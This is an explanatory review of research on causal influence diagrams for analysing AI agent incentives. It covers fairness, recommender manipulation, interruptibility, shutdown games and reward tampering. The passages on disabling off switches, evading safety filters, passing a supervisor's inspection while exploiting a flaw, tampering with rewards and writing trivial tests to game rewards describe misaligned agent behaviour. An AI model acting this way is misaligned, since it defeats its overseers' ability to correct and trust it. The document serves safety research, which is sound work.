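# DeepMind's 2021 progress review of causal influence diagrams

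## What the 2021 review reports and how its diagrams work

An AI agent that maximises an objective often has reason to do things nobody asked for, because they help it meet that objective. A causal influence diagram (CID) is a graph for working out what those things are before anyone builds the agent. On 30 June 2021 Tom Everitt, Ryan Carey, Lewis Hammond, James Fox, Eric Langlois and Shane Legg posted *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams*, a review of two years' work. It appeared on DeepMind Safety Research's Medium page and on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for technical AI safety. Everitt and Legg worked at DeepMind, Google's London AI laboratory, Carey and Fox at Oxford, and Langlois at Toronto.

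The 2021 review responds to worries that agents may have incentives to avoid correction, manipulate their users, or interfere with their own learning. Training schemes shape these incentives in ways that are easy to miss, so the six researchers wanted a formal theory that would derive an agent's incentives from a description of its situation.

### Two papers from 2019

Decision analysts have drawn influence diagrams since the mid-1970s, long before this programme began. Computer scientists later devised tests that remove useless observations from a diagram, mostly to speed up the search for a good policy (a rule that maps what an agent observes to what it does). In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) used tests of this kind to study which variables an agent making a single decision has an incentive to observe before deciding,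 and which it has an incentive to control. They proved that the arrows alone determine whether each incentive is possible. Their running example is a machine learning system that recommends a daily calorie intake to improve a user's fitness. The right intake depends on how active the user is, which the system cannot measure, so it relies on the step count from a fitness tracker.

The second paper is more directly about AI safety. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) redraws the main proposals for safe artificial general intelligence (AI that can exceed human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks) in this one notation, so that differences that are hard to spot in prose appear as different arrows. In reward modelling, for instance, an agent learns what people want from their feedback, and its reward comes from the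 learned model. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the agent also has to infer what a person wants, but its reward comes directly from the person's actual preferences. The path from preferences to reward therefore runs through the feedback data in the first diagram and bypasses it in the second.

The researchers also diagrammed a system that answers questions about the future and earns reward when its answers come true. If people act on the answers, a causal path runs from the answer through the state of the world to the reward. For example, a trusted prediction that a company will fail could make it fail, earning the system full reward. One proposed fix, the counterfactual oracle, breaks this path in the diagram by basing the reward on what would have happened if nobody had read the answer.

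### Reading a diagram

The 2021 review explains the notation with a one-step Markov decision process (MDP). MDPs are the standard model of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. In an MDP, the agent acts, and the next state of the world depends only on the current state and the action. The one-step version has four variables: the starting state S1, the agent's action A1, the next state S2 and the reward R2.

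A1 is a decision node, which the review draws as a square. R2 is a utility node, drawn as a diamond, and stands for what the agent maximises. The two states are chance nodes, drawn with rounded edges. Chance nodes represent everything in a CID that the agent neither chooses nor directly maximises. Four arrows connect these four nodes.

| Arrow | Kind | Meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| S1 → S2 | causal | the starting state affects the later one |
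| A1 → S2 | causal | the action affects the later state |
| S2 → R2 | causal | the later state determines the reward |
| S1 → A1 | information link | the agent knows S1 when it chooses A1 |

Any arrow into a decision node is an information link. The link does not specify whether or how the agent responds to what it knows.

A diagram therefore specifies the agent's decisions, its objectives, the causal relationships in its environment, and the limits on its information, but no probabilities. Most of its content lies in the missing arrows. For example, the missing arrow from A1 to R2 means that the action can affect the reward only through S2. This is a substantial claim about the world, and an agent that could directly change its own reward counter would need a different diagram.

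### Interventions and policies

A causal arrow from one variable to another means that changing the first from outside the system could change the second, not just that the two are correlated. Such an outside change is called an intervention. It affects variables downstream of the changed one and leaves those upstream as they were.

Suppose the agent is a thermostat (the numbers are only for illustration). The room starts cold or hot with equal probability, and the thermostat senses which before it either heats or cools. Heating a cold room or cooling a hot one makes it comfortable unless the equipment breaks down, which happens one time in ten. The wrong action never works. The reward is 1 for a comfortable room and 0 otherwise.

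If the thermostat instead always heats, finding the room comfortable is enough to infer with certainty that it started out cold. But making the room comfortable by other means reveals nothing about how it started, and the odds stay even, because setting S2 does not affect S1 even though the two are correlated.

To do such calculations in general, a diagram needs numbers. Everitt, Carey, Langlois and colleagues supply them in *Agent Incentives* (2021), the paper behind the review's main results, with what they call a structural causal influence model:

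$$M = \langle G, \mathcal{E}, F, P \rangle$$

Here $G$ is the CID. $\mathcal{E}$ contains one background variable for each node, representing chance factors the diagram leaves out, such as the equipment failure. $F$ contains a function for every node except the decisions, which computes the node's value from its parents in the graph and its background variable. $P$ is a probability distribution over the background variables, which are independent of one another.

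The decision nodes get no function because the choice is up to the agent. A policy $\pi$ fills the gap: it is a function from what the agent observes (plus some private randomness, if it wants to randomise) to an action. Once $\pi$ is in place, every variable has a function and $M_\pi$ is an ordinary causal model of the kind that the computer scientist Judea Pearl made standard. To intervene on a variable, one replaces its function with a constant, leaves the other functions alone and recomputes. One can also calculate the policy's expected utility,

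$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum U\Big],$$

where the sum runs over the utility nodes. An optimal policy makes this as large as possible. For the thermostat, constant heating is worth 0.45, and matching the action to the room is worth 0.9, which is optimal. Without the information link from S1 to A1, the thermostat could do no better than 0.45.

This model uses functions and background variables where the 2019 paper on single decisions used conditional probabilities. These additions allow questions about a particular occasion, such as whether the room would have been comfortable if the thermostat had cooled, given that the equipment was working today. To answer, one holds the background variables fixed, changes the action and recomputes the outcome. Some of the incentive concepts in *Agent Incentives* depend on such comparisons.

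### Two assumptions

The incentive results assume that the modeller knows the causal structure and that the agent is optimal. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues listed both assumptions among the limitations of their 2019 paper.

Knowing the structure is a demanding condition. A directed path should run from X to Y exactly when an outside change to X could affect Y, and the diagram must also represent the statistical independencies correctly. Even then, the modeller must decide how finely to divide the world into variables, and leaving out a dangerous one can make the diagram look safe. In the basic MDP, the rule that turns states into rewards is fixed, so no test can reveal an incentive to tamper with it. The incentive appeared when Everitt, Kumar and colleagues made the reward rule a variable that the agent's actions can change.

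Everitt, Ortega and colleagues conceded that perfect rationality is "almost always unrealistic". They defended assuming it because rational behaviour is the limit that increasingly intelligent systems approach, so it indicates what an agent is striving towards. This defence seems reasonable but limited. It treats an incentive as a pressure on behaviour, which a weak system may fail to follow, and it leaves out harms that come from incompetence. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues noted that this kind of analysis barely captures problems of bounded rationality or inputs crafted to fool an imperfect system.

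The first assumption requires a lot, but the 2021 review argues that weaker information, such as statistical data about the environment, is often not enough to infer an agent's incentives if the causal relationships are unknown. This is because how an agent can achieve its objective depends on how that objective is causally related to things the agent can influence. An appendix to *Agent Incentives* gives the supporting argument.

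In a variant of the fitness example, physical activity leaves the user with dirty gym clothes. Dirtying the clothes some other way would not make the user fitter, so the system gains nothing by controlling them. If the arrow from activity to dirty clothes were reversed, so that dirty clothes caused activity, the system would gain from dirtying them. With suitable probabilities, the two cases produce exactly the same statistics, so no amount of passive observation could tell them apart.

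The word "often" in the review's argument is needed, though. Dirty clothes are evidence of activity in both worlds, so the system would benefit from seeing them in either. Fox, Everitt and colleagues note in *PyCID* (2021) that the definition of value of information (whether the agent could do better if it observed a variable before deciding) also works in influence diagrams whose arrows are only statistical. The argument applies instead to questions about control.

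### What the review counts as progress

The review first lists four incentive concepts, each with a test that uses only the diagram. Two are old ideas from decision analysis, value of information and value of control. A variable has value of control if the agent could do better by setting it. The other two concepts are new. The response incentive concerns what an optimal agent reacts to, and the instrumental control incentive concerns what it has both reason and ability to influence.

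The review then reports two applications to reinforcement learning. One is about how different learning algorithms behave when people interrupt them or override their actions. The other is about reward tampering, where an agent inappropriately influences the process that computes its reward. Another paper extends the diagrams to several agents with separate objectives.

Fox and colleagues also built PyCID, a Python library for causal influence diagrams. The other Python libraries available in 2021 either handled only ordinary probabilistic graphs or wrapped C++ code that the team found hard to install and that did not cover causal or multi-agent diagrams. PyCID needs only a list of arrows and the names of the decision and utility nodes to report which variables can carry which incentives. If the user adds probabilities, it also finds optimal policies, computes the effects of interventions,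 and searches for equilibria between several agents. In the simplest example in their paper, a university's model predicts whether an applicant will get high or low grades from an application that is either good or poor. The solver returns the obvious policy of predicting high grades for a good application and low grades for a poor one, with an expected utility of 1. When the paper came out, the incentive tests covered only diagrams with a single decision. The 2025 *pycid* entry in the software index ecosyste.ms lists the last code change as September 2023.

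Lastly, Everitt and colleagues found it encouraging that "several other research groups have adopted CIDs", and cited three examples. The most instructive is *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019), which describes an agent designed to maximize only the current episode's reward. The agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, and opening the door ends the episode. The paper's diagram of this set-up follows CID conventions. It contains no path from the agent's actions through the outside world to the current episode's reward, so power outside the room can't help the agent increase that reward.

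Cohen and colleagues also considered the agent's own model of the world, which it has to learn and which guides its actions. The agent might come to believe that its reward is whatever number is stored in the computer's memory, and that someone it had tricked could change that number after the door opened. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, this belief fits the agent's experience as well as the true one does. The researchers concluded that "nice" properties of a diagram do not immediately imply that the agent behaves "nicely", and their safety proof needed a further assumption about how much memory the bad world-models require.

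In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) studied agents that learn their reward function while acting on it. In one example, a child will take up whichever career a parent recommends. If the mother would recommend banking and the father medicine, the child can determine the career by choosing which parent to ask. Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process uninfluenceable when the reward function depends only on the environment, so that it is not downstream of the agent's policy in the causal graph. The third piece of work is Koen Holtman's framework for making agents indifferent to human intervention.

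This is weaker evidence of outside adoption than it sounds. Legg co-wrote both the Armstrong paper and the 2021 review, and two of the Armstrong paper's other three authors were at DeepMind. Its figures are also ordinary causal graphs without special decision nodes. Hutter had previously worked with Everitt on a paper about reward tampering. The notation did stay in use, however. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses CIDs to formalise the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows.

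The 2021 review closes with four directions for further research:

1. Extend the incentive concepts to settings with several decisions and several agents.
2. Apply them to fairness and to more problems in the safety of artificial general intelligence.
3. Analyse known limitations, namely the issues that Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman had raised and the fact that an objective can encourage influence as a side effect, which the instrumental control incentive does not capture.
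4. Examine the philosophical foundations, and make clearer what decision and utility nodes stand for.

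## Four kinds of incentive and how to read them from a diagram

Two of the review's four incentives concern the information that reaches a decision, and the other two concern the decision's influence. The two older concepts, value of information and value of control, depend only on whether observing or setting a variable would be useful. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) argues that this overstates what drives an agent. By that standard, a chess program always has an incentive to make its opponent resign at once, although no move can bring that about, and a pilot has an incentive to observe the altitude even when the sensors are broken beyond repair. The newer concepts, the response incentive and the instrumental control incentive, also depend on what the agent can detect or affect.

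*Agent Incentives* defines all four kinds of incentive for diagrams with a single decision D. Such a diagram can still represent a model that predicts labels from examples or the choice of one policy for a whole MDP.

### Value of information

Take a variable X that the decision cannot affect. Work out the best expected utility any policy can reach with an information link from X to D, and then the best without it. X has value of information if the link helps:

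$$V^*(M_{X \to D}) > V^*(M_{X \not\to D})$$

For the thermostat, these numbers were 0.9 and 0.45.

The graphical test relies on d-separation, a standard way to tell from a causal graph which variables can carry information about each other. A path between two variables can follow arrows in either direction. Information passes along a chain A → B → C or a fork A ← B → C unless someone observes B, which blocks the path. A collision A → B ← C blocks the path unless someone observes B or something downstream of it. For example, rain and a sprinkler may be unrelated, but once you know the lawn is wet, learning that the sprinkler was off makes rain much more likely. Two variables are d-separated, given some observations, if every path between them is blocked, and d-connected otherwise.

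A diagram permits value of information for a variable X exactly when, with a link added from X to the decision D, X is d-connected to a utility node downstream of D, given D and the agent's other observations.

One direction of this result was already known: a d-separated observation provides no new information about utility, so the agent can ignore it. The converse is harder to prove, because d-connection means that X and utility may be statistically dependent, but a dependence need not change the best attainable score. *Agent Incentives* contains the first correct proof, which builds a suitable model for any diagram that passes the test. In the simplest case, X reveals a fair coin toss, and the utility is 1 if the decision matches the coin and 0 otherwise. The agent's expected utility is then 1 with X and 0.5 without it. If the path contains collisions, each colliding variable records whether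 two coins differ, and the agent needs X to work out the coin that determines the utility.

### Response incentives and fairness

Suppose a university trains a model to predict applicants' grades from their gender and high school. In the diagram, race affects which high school a student attends, the school affects the quality of their education, and education affects the grade. Gender, by assumption, has no effect on grades. The model's utility is its accuracy. Given the high school, gender is d-separated from accuracy, so only the information link from high school is useful.

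A variable X has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to it. This means that for each such policy there is some intervention $x$ and some setting $\varepsilon$ of the background variables for which

$$D_x(\varepsilon) \neq D(\varepsilon),$$

where $D_x$ is the decision the agent would have made had X been set to $x$. To test for it, delete all useless information links and look for a directed path from X to D. Race has one, through high school. The only path from gender disappears with the useless link.

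Race has no value of information here, because an applicant's high school already provides any information about the grade that race could. Adding race as an input would not improve the model's predictions, but its best predictions still depend on race.

This matters for counterfactual fairness, which Kusner and colleagues defined in 2017. A decision is counterfactually fair if changing a person's sensitive attribute, such as race, would not have changed the probability of any decision about them. *Agent Incentives* proves that all optimal policies are counterfactually unfair with respect to an attribute exactly when that attribute has a response incentive. If gender has no response incentive, a badly trained model that observes gender could still discriminate by it, but doing so would not make the model more accurate.

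The suggested fix is to withhold the high school from the model. This removes the response incentive on race but gives race possible value of information. If another input correlates with race, the model has an incentive to use that input.

The 2021 review listed fairness as a direction for further work. Ashurst, Carey and colleagues (2022) studied it with a different measure in *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions*, comparing the gap between two groups' average predictions with the gap between their average true outcomes. If the gap in predictions is larger, the model has introduced unfairness that was not in the labels.

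In their example, 80% of male applicants for a job have maths degrees and 20% have statistics degrees, and for women the shares are reversed. Mathematicians pass a hiring test 51% of the time and statisticians 49%, so the pass rates of men and women differ by only 0.012. But a model that must predict pass or fail, and loses a point for each mistake, does best by predicting that every mathematician will pass and every statistician will fail, which widens the gap to 0.6. If the model instead outputs a probability and minimises squared error, the gap stays at 0.012.

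Ashurst and colleagues proved that a diagram permits an incentive for this kind of unfairness exactly when some useful input is d-connected to the sensitive attribute. They also found that giving the model the attribute removes the incentive under squared error and similar losses. Under these losses, the optimal prediction is the expected outcome given the inputs. When the attribute is an input, the predictions for each group average to that group's true mean, so the model adds nothing to the gap between groups.

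This is hard to reconcile with the grade example, where the fix was to withhold information about race from the model. A designer has to decide which kind of fairness matters before the diagram can help much.

### Control and instrumental control

To define value of control, let the agent choose the rule that generates X as well as its own policy. X has positive value of control if this raises the best attainable utility:

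$$\max_{g^X} V^*(M_{g^X}) > V^*(M)$$

Here $g^X$ is the new rule for X, $M_{g^X}$ is the model with that rule in place, and $V^*$ is again the best expected utility any policy can reach. The test is whether there is a directed path from X to a utility node, again after deleting useless information links. Those links are deleted because an agent can benefit from controlling X by making an observation more informative, but this doesn't help if the agent can ignore that observation.

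Now consider a system that recommends posts to maximise clicks. The posts and the user's opinions determine the clicks, and the posts also shift the opinions. The user's original opinions have value of control, since the system would benefit from a user who already liked whatever it had to offer. But it can't change the past. The instrumental control incentive excludes such cases. It exists on X, given what the agent has observed ($\mathbf{pa}^D$), if for every optimal policy $\pi^*$ some alternative decision $d$ gives

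$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\,\mathcal{U}_{X_d} - \mathcal{U} \,\big|\, \mathbf{pa}^D\,\big] \neq 0.$$

Here $\mathcal{U}$ is total utility, and $\mathcal{U}_{X_d}$ is what it would be if X took the value it would have had under $d$, while the agent's actual decision determined everything else. The test is whether a directed path runs from D through X to a utility node. Such a path runs through the user's influenced opinions but not the original ones.

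Koen Holtman supplied some useful percentages in a comment on Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman's *Counterfactual control incentives* (2021). A system picks five posts, which the user sees one after another until they fail to click. They click a cat post 50% of the time. They click a first panda post only 40% of the time, but doing so makes them so keen on pandas that they click every later one. The expected totals, calculated here from those percentages, are:

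| Sequence | Expected clicks | Expected clicks if opinions stayed as they were |
| --- | --- | --- |
| five cat posts | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| five panda posts | 2.0 | 0.66 |

The best policy is to show pandas. If the system showed pandas but the user's opinion stayed as it would have been if the system had shown cats, the system would get 0.66 clicks instead of 2.0. Because the expected number of clicks differs, the system has an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinion.

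*Agent Incentives* proposes to remove this incentive by rewarding the system for the clicks that a separately trained model of the user's original opinions would predict. No path then runs from influenced opinions to utility. The redesigned system shows cats because they score 0.97 against 0.66, but its owner loses about half the real clicks.

Before turning to whether this repair works, it helps to have the four tests side by side.

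| Incentive on X | What the diagram must contain |
| --- | --- |
| value of information | a d-connection from X to downstream utility, given the decision and other observations, after adding X → D |
| response incentive | a directed path from X to D, after deleting useless information links |
| value of control | a directed path from X to utility, after the same deletion |
| instrumental control incentive | a directed path from D through X to utility |

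If the test fails, no model with that diagram has the incentive, but if it succeeds, at least one does, though not necessarily the one at hand. Suppose the panda enthusiasts clicked later panda posts 45% of the time instead of always. Showing five pandas would then yield about 0.71 clicks, so the system would show cats anyway, and the user's view of pandas would make no difference to its score. The incentive would be gone, though the diagram would be the same. The diagram also doesn't show how strong an incentive is. Nobody had established how often a model has an incentive that its diagram permits when Carey (2024) discussed the question in his Oxford doctoral thesis, *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*.

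### Swords and maces

Armstrong and Gorman argued that the redesign can fail. They considered a mobile game that chooses opponents for new players to sell them weapons. A new player who loses to an expert with an expensive weapon may credit the weapon for the expert's win. To discourage such matches, the designers have the matchmaking system maximise the purchases it would predict if the player's ranking of the weapons had not changed.

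Suppose the choice is between a longsword and a flashier, more expensive sword that is no better in play. Either opponent teaches the player that swords are useful, and only the ranking differs. Once the original ranking is restored, the system predicts that the player will buy the cheaper longsword in both cases, so it has no incentive to show off the flashy one.

The problem is harder if the flashy sword is replaced with an expensive mace, which is also no better than the longsword. Losing to an expert with a mace inflates the player's ranking of maces, but it also teaches them how to use one. Ranking and skill now have mutual information, which means that knowing one helps to predict the other. The system's data include only players who learned the sword, kept their original ranking and buy longswords, and players who learned the mace, came to overrate it and buy maces. The redesign requires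 a prediction about players who learned the mace but kept their original ranking, and the data include no such players.

Two predictors fit its data equally well. One predicts purchases from the ranking, and with it the redesign works. The other predicts them from skill, so restoring the original ranking changes nothing and the system keeps promoting maces. More data is only a partial remedy, because the few players who fit the description may be unusual. Armstrong and Gorman imagined an artist who ignores how powerful the weapons are and buys the mace for its looks. The system might then generalize from that one artist to everyone.

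Everitt agreed in the comments that an agent may still change a variable as a side effect, even when there is no control incentive on it. The concept covers variables the agent has reason to use as a means, so he and his co-authors had renamed it from "control incentive" to "instrumental control incentive". Armstrong thought the danger was greater, because with mutual information an agent can learn to behave as if it were deliberately manipulating the variable. Everitt acknowledged that there might be "some interesting subtleties lurking there".

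This objection does not refute the theorem, because the theorem assumes that the agent maximises the utility in the diagram, and the skill-based predictor leads the system to maximise something else. But a designer cannot easily tell the two predictors apart by their performance. The test also permits an instrumental control incentive on skill, which has its own path to purchases. Someone worried only about rankings could easily miss this incentive.

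### Side effects and path-specific objectives

An extended version of *Agent Incentives*, a chapter of Carey's thesis, adds a concept that includes side effects. An agent has an impact incentive on X if every optimal policy moves X, on average, more than some threshold distance from where a chosen baseline policy would leave it. The diagram permits one exactly when X and some utility node are both downstream of the decision. X need not lie between the decision and the utility node. This test rules out little, because if the decision can affect utility at all, the diagram permits an impact incentive on everything else the decision can affect.

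One response is to penalise the agent for moving X away from its baseline. X then affects the agent's score, which gives the agent an instrumental control incentive, even if it had none before, to keep X near that baseline. Carey recommends this when designers know how the variable should behave, for example if they want a recommender to counteract extremist content that other people are promoting. He prefers a path-specific objective if the concern is manipulation and users should remain free to develop new tastes.

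Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, developed this second approach, which generalises the recommender redesign. The designer marks part of the world as "delicate", meaning hard to specify a reward for and easy to manipulate. The agent counts only the effects on its reward that do not pass through the delicate part. It works these out by assuming that the delicate part develops as it would have under some default behaviour.

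In the simplest example, an agent is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns a reward of 1 and the short path earns 10, but a person is blocking the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. An agent with a path-specific objective evaluates its options as if the person will stay put, so it takes the long path. It still takes the short path if the person has already fallen in by accident, because it can respond to the person's position but has no incentive to change it.

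This makes the agent safe only if the delicate part is also stable, meaning that unintended influence on it is unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues tested a simulated recommender in which users grew more interested in whatever topics they saw. The path-specific objective slowed the drift in users' preferences without noticeably reducing accuracy, but it did not stop the drift. Even random recommendations caused some. The researchers connected this to Armstrong and Gorman's concern that the content that interests a user most may also happen to be content that would radicalise them. They could show that a system was unstable by finding an example, but they had no general way to prove that a system was stable.

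The method is also difficult to apply because it requires an estimate of how opinions would have developed under the default behaviour. Experiments alone cannot provide this estimate beyond a single time step, so designers need a simulator or further assumptions.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) applied the instrumental control test to the training of language-model agents. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an action for everything that follows from it, which can teach an agent to set up a later exploit. MONA rewards each action only for its immediate result plus an overseer's judgement of how useful it will be later. The diagram therefore has no path from an action through later states to the reward for that action, so the agent has no incentive to control those states.

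In one experiment, a model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, but not on how thorough they were. The model given ordinary training wrote simple tests that were trivial to pass, and its code did badly on separate, high-quality tests. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward but did much better on the separate tests. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that an incentive to mislead the overseer about the current action remains. They also found that the multi-step exploits can return if the overseer's approval depends on how actions turn out.

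That last finding fits a warning in Carey's thesis about where to draw the boundary of the agent. In Q-learning, a system estimates the long-run reward of each available action and picks the action with the highest estimate. If the whole learner is the agent, it may have an instrumental control incentive on the next state of the world, but if the agent is only the component that picks the highest estimate, its effect on the next state is a side effect. Both diagrams describe the same system with the same behavior, so the absence of an incentive in a diagram is reassuring only if there is a good reason to draw the agent that way.

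### More than one decision

The review's first proposal for further research was to extend these concepts to diagrams with several decisions. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt, 2022) did this for value of information. A diagram is soluble if the agent can always work out the best rule for a later decision without knowing which rules it followed earlier. The paper's test deletes useless information links one at a time and rechecks the rest after each deletion, because removing one link can make another useless. An observation of a chance node can have value if and only if its link remains at the end. The researchers also added the test to PyCID.

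The result does not cover an agent's observations of its own past decisions. Suppose two decisions both affect utility, and the agent observes the first when making the second. The link from the first to the second passes the test, but the agent can choose the best first decision in advance, so observing it later doesn't help.

Such a memory can matter in diagrams that are not soluble. Carey, Lee and Evans (2024), in *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems*, give the example of an agent that sees a coin, makes one decision, and then forgets the coin. It scores 1 if its second decision matches the coin and 0 otherwise. If it can see its first decision, it can use that decision to record the coin and always score 1. Otherwise, its best expected score is 0.5. Existing tests could not settle this case. Carey and colleagues proved that one condition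 of the strongest available test is necessary for a wide class of diagrams like this one, but left open whether the whole test is complete.

The other incentives are further complicated because what matters at one decision can depend on what the agent does at another. Suppose a lock has the combination 9-9. An agent that has entered the first 9 has an incentive to control the second digit, but an agent that has entered an 8 has none, since the lock will stay shut regardless. Carey showed that one can still apply the single-decision tests for response, instrumental control and impact incentives by treating all decisions but one as chance nodes. If a test rules out an incentive, the full problem has no such incentive, whatever the agent does at its other decisions. He did not prove that the tests rule out every incentive that the diagram makes impossible.

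## Interruption and reward tampering

In both of the review's applications to reinforcement learning, an incentive disappears when the agent's objective no longer counts the causal path that creates it, even though the path can still exist in the world. A supervisor's off switch affects how much reward a robot collects, but if the robot's learning algorithm calculates as though the switch did nothing, then by that calculation the robot gains nothing from disabling it. A diagram meant to predict what the robot will do therefore has to show the problem its algorithm solves, which may differ from the situation the robot is in.

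### When someone else can change the action

People sometimes need to override an agent while it learns, for example to stop an autonomous car from leaving the road. The agent may then learn to evade these overrides. William Saunders and colleagues trained a filter to block an agent's dangerous actions, and the agent learned to produce inputs that defeated the filter.

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, studied which algorithms learn this kind of evasion. They extended the MDP to a modified-action MDP by adding a rule $P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$, which gives the probability that the agent actually performs action $a$ in state $s$ when its policy is $\pi$. In an ordinary MDP, this is the probability that the policy gives to $a$. In a modified-action MDP, the rule can also represent a human override, a damaged motor, or a supervisor who inspects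 the agent's neural network and lets the agent proceed only if satisfied.

Three of the four algorithms they compared keep a table of values $Q(s,a)$, which estimate the long-run reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$. After each step, they correct the estimate:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma\,Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

Here $r$ is the reward just received, $s'$ is the next state, $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction, and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. The action $a$ is the one the agent actually performed. The algorithms differ in which next action $a'$ they use to value the next state.

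Suppose an agent gets a reward of 10 for reaching a goal (the numbers are illustrative). On the direct route, a supervisor halts the agent half the time, and it then gets no reward. Taking a detour to disable the off switch prevents this but reduces the reward by 1.

Q-learning sets $a'$ to the action with the highest value, which is to keep going. When the supervisor halts the agent, the resulting zero lowers the value of halting but not of keeping going. The agent therefore values the direct route at 10 and the detour at 9, so it leaves the switch alone. Virtual Sarsa draws $a'$ from the agent's own policy, whether or not the supervisor would allow that action. As the policy settles on the best actions, virtual Sarsa arrives at the same values as Q-learning.

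Empirical Sarsa uses the next action the agent actually performs. Half the time that action is to halt, so the direct route is worth only 5 and the agent takes the detour. However, the agent still compares its current options as if it will perform whichever one it picks. It therefore avoids states where overrides are likely, but once in such a state, it doesn't change its choice to avoid triggering an override.

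The fourth algorithm is a black-box search, which tries out whole policies and keeps those that receive the most reward. That reward reflects every effect of an override, so the algorithm can learn both to disable the switch and to make its policy look harmless to an inspector.

Langlois and Everitt trained each algorithm 15 times, for 100 million steps, in two small gridworlds. One had an off switch like the one above. In the other, the agent could drink a bottle of whisky for a small reward, but many of its moves then became random and it had trouble reaching its goal.

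| Algorithm | Overrides it counts | Disabled the off switch? | Drank the whisky? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Q-learning | none | no | yes |
| virtual Sarsa | none | no | yes |
| empirical Sarsa | future ones | yes | no |
| black-box search | all | yes | no |

No algorithm did what a designer would want in both the whisky and interruption environments, because drunkenness and interruption both change the agent's actions, and an algorithm that ignores one also ignores the other. If the designer can tell them apart, Q-learning can record the action the agent chose before the whisky changed it. The random stumbling then counts as part of the environment's response, and the agent learns to stay sober. This doesn't work for overrides that depend on what the policy would do in other states.

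In a third environment, a supervisor checked the agent's policy in simulation. Black-box search found a policy that behaved well in the simulation but exploited a flaw in the real task.

Jan Leike and colleagues, who designed the off-switch and whisky worlds, had suggested that an algorithm's response to overrides depends on whether it learns about the policy it is following, as Sarsa does, or about the best policy, as Q-learning does. Virtual Sarsa is a counterexample, since it learns about its own policy and still ignores overrides.

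The proofs cover only learners that store a separate value for every state and action, and only in the limit where the agent tries every combination infinitely often. Overrides can prevent this by keeping the agent away from some actions. Empirical Sarsa may not even have a stable policy to converge to. Late in the off-switch training runs, virtual Sarsa became more likely to disable the switch, which Langlois and Everitt attributed to instability from a fixed learning rate.

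### Shutdown games

An agent that is indifferent to its off switch may still be unsafe to switch off. It has no reason to disable the switch, but it also has no reason to repair a broken one, and it may have started other programs that will keep running after it stops. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) gives conditions that guarantee safety. In its setting, which Carey's thesis calls a shutdown game, an AI system acts, a person may ask it to shut down, and the system then decides whether to comply. The person's utility depends on whether the system and any agents it has created stop.

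In one example, a chatbot is trained to keep people talking. The user is equally likely to gain 1 or lose 1 from further conversation, and gets 0 if the chatbot shuts down. If the chatbot is honest and obedient, the user's expected utility is 0.5. If it manipulates the user into requesting the opposite of what is good for them and then obeys, their expected utility is −0.5.

Obedience alone is therefore not enough. Carey and Everitt proved that the person's expected utility is at least 0, a neutral baseline, under three conditions:

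- The system is obedient, meaning that it would shut down whenever the person asked, even if it never expected the request.
- The person is vigilant, meaning that they ask for shutdown whenever they would expect, given what they know, to be better off with the system off.
- The system is cautious, meaning that shutting it down would give the person an expected utility of at least 0.

When shutdown is the better option, a vigilant person asks for it and an obedient system complies. Otherwise, carrying on is at least as good as shutting down. The person therefore does at least as well as if the system had always shut down, and caution ensures that always shutting down would give them a utility of at least 0.

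Without caution, a system could escape shutdown by making itself indispensable. Even with all three conditions, it could manipulate people if it did enough good at the same time. Carey and Everitt imagine a system that cures cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power.

Cutting a causal path achieves only part of this. Under causal indifference, a kind of path-specific objective, a system prepares for a shutdown request but plans as though it could not affect whether one comes. The system then has no incentive to prevent the request and has a reason not to create agents that would refuse to stop. But it also has no incentive to give the person the information they need to stay vigilant.

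Carey and Everitt also propose an algorithm that imposes all three conditions directly. Applying it exactly requires the person's true utility function, because vigilance and caution both depend on that function. They acknowledge that a designer who had the function could build a system to maximise it, which would make shutdown instructions much less useful.

### Tampering with the reward function

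A reward usually comes from a computer program that receives information about the world and returns a number. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) distinguish two ways an agent can interfere with this process. It tampers with the reward function if it rewrites the program or improperly influences the feedback that trains it. It tampers with the function's inputs if it feeds the program misleading information, like a self-driving car that exploits a GPS bug so that it seems to have arrived. Language models that pad their answers because longer ones score better, an example in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), exploit a flawed reward without tampering with the function or its inputs.

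To study the first kind of tampering, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues used a gridworld in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds there and no rocks. At each step, the agent receives

$$R_t = \Theta^{\text{diamond}}_t \cdot (\text{diamonds in goal area}) + \Theta^{\text{rock}}_t \cdot (\text{rocks in goal area}).$$

Each $\Theta$ is either 1 or −1. Both start with the wrong sign, so rocks earn reward and diamonds lose it. If the agent walks over the user's tile, the user corrects both values. The agent can also flip either value by stepping on a particular tile. The researchers deduced what an optimal agent of each of five designs would do.

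| Agent | Reward function it maximises | Behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| standard | whichever is in force at each step | sets both values to 1 and collects rocks and diamonds |
| current-RF, planning for changes | the one in force now | avoids the user and the tiles, and collects rocks |
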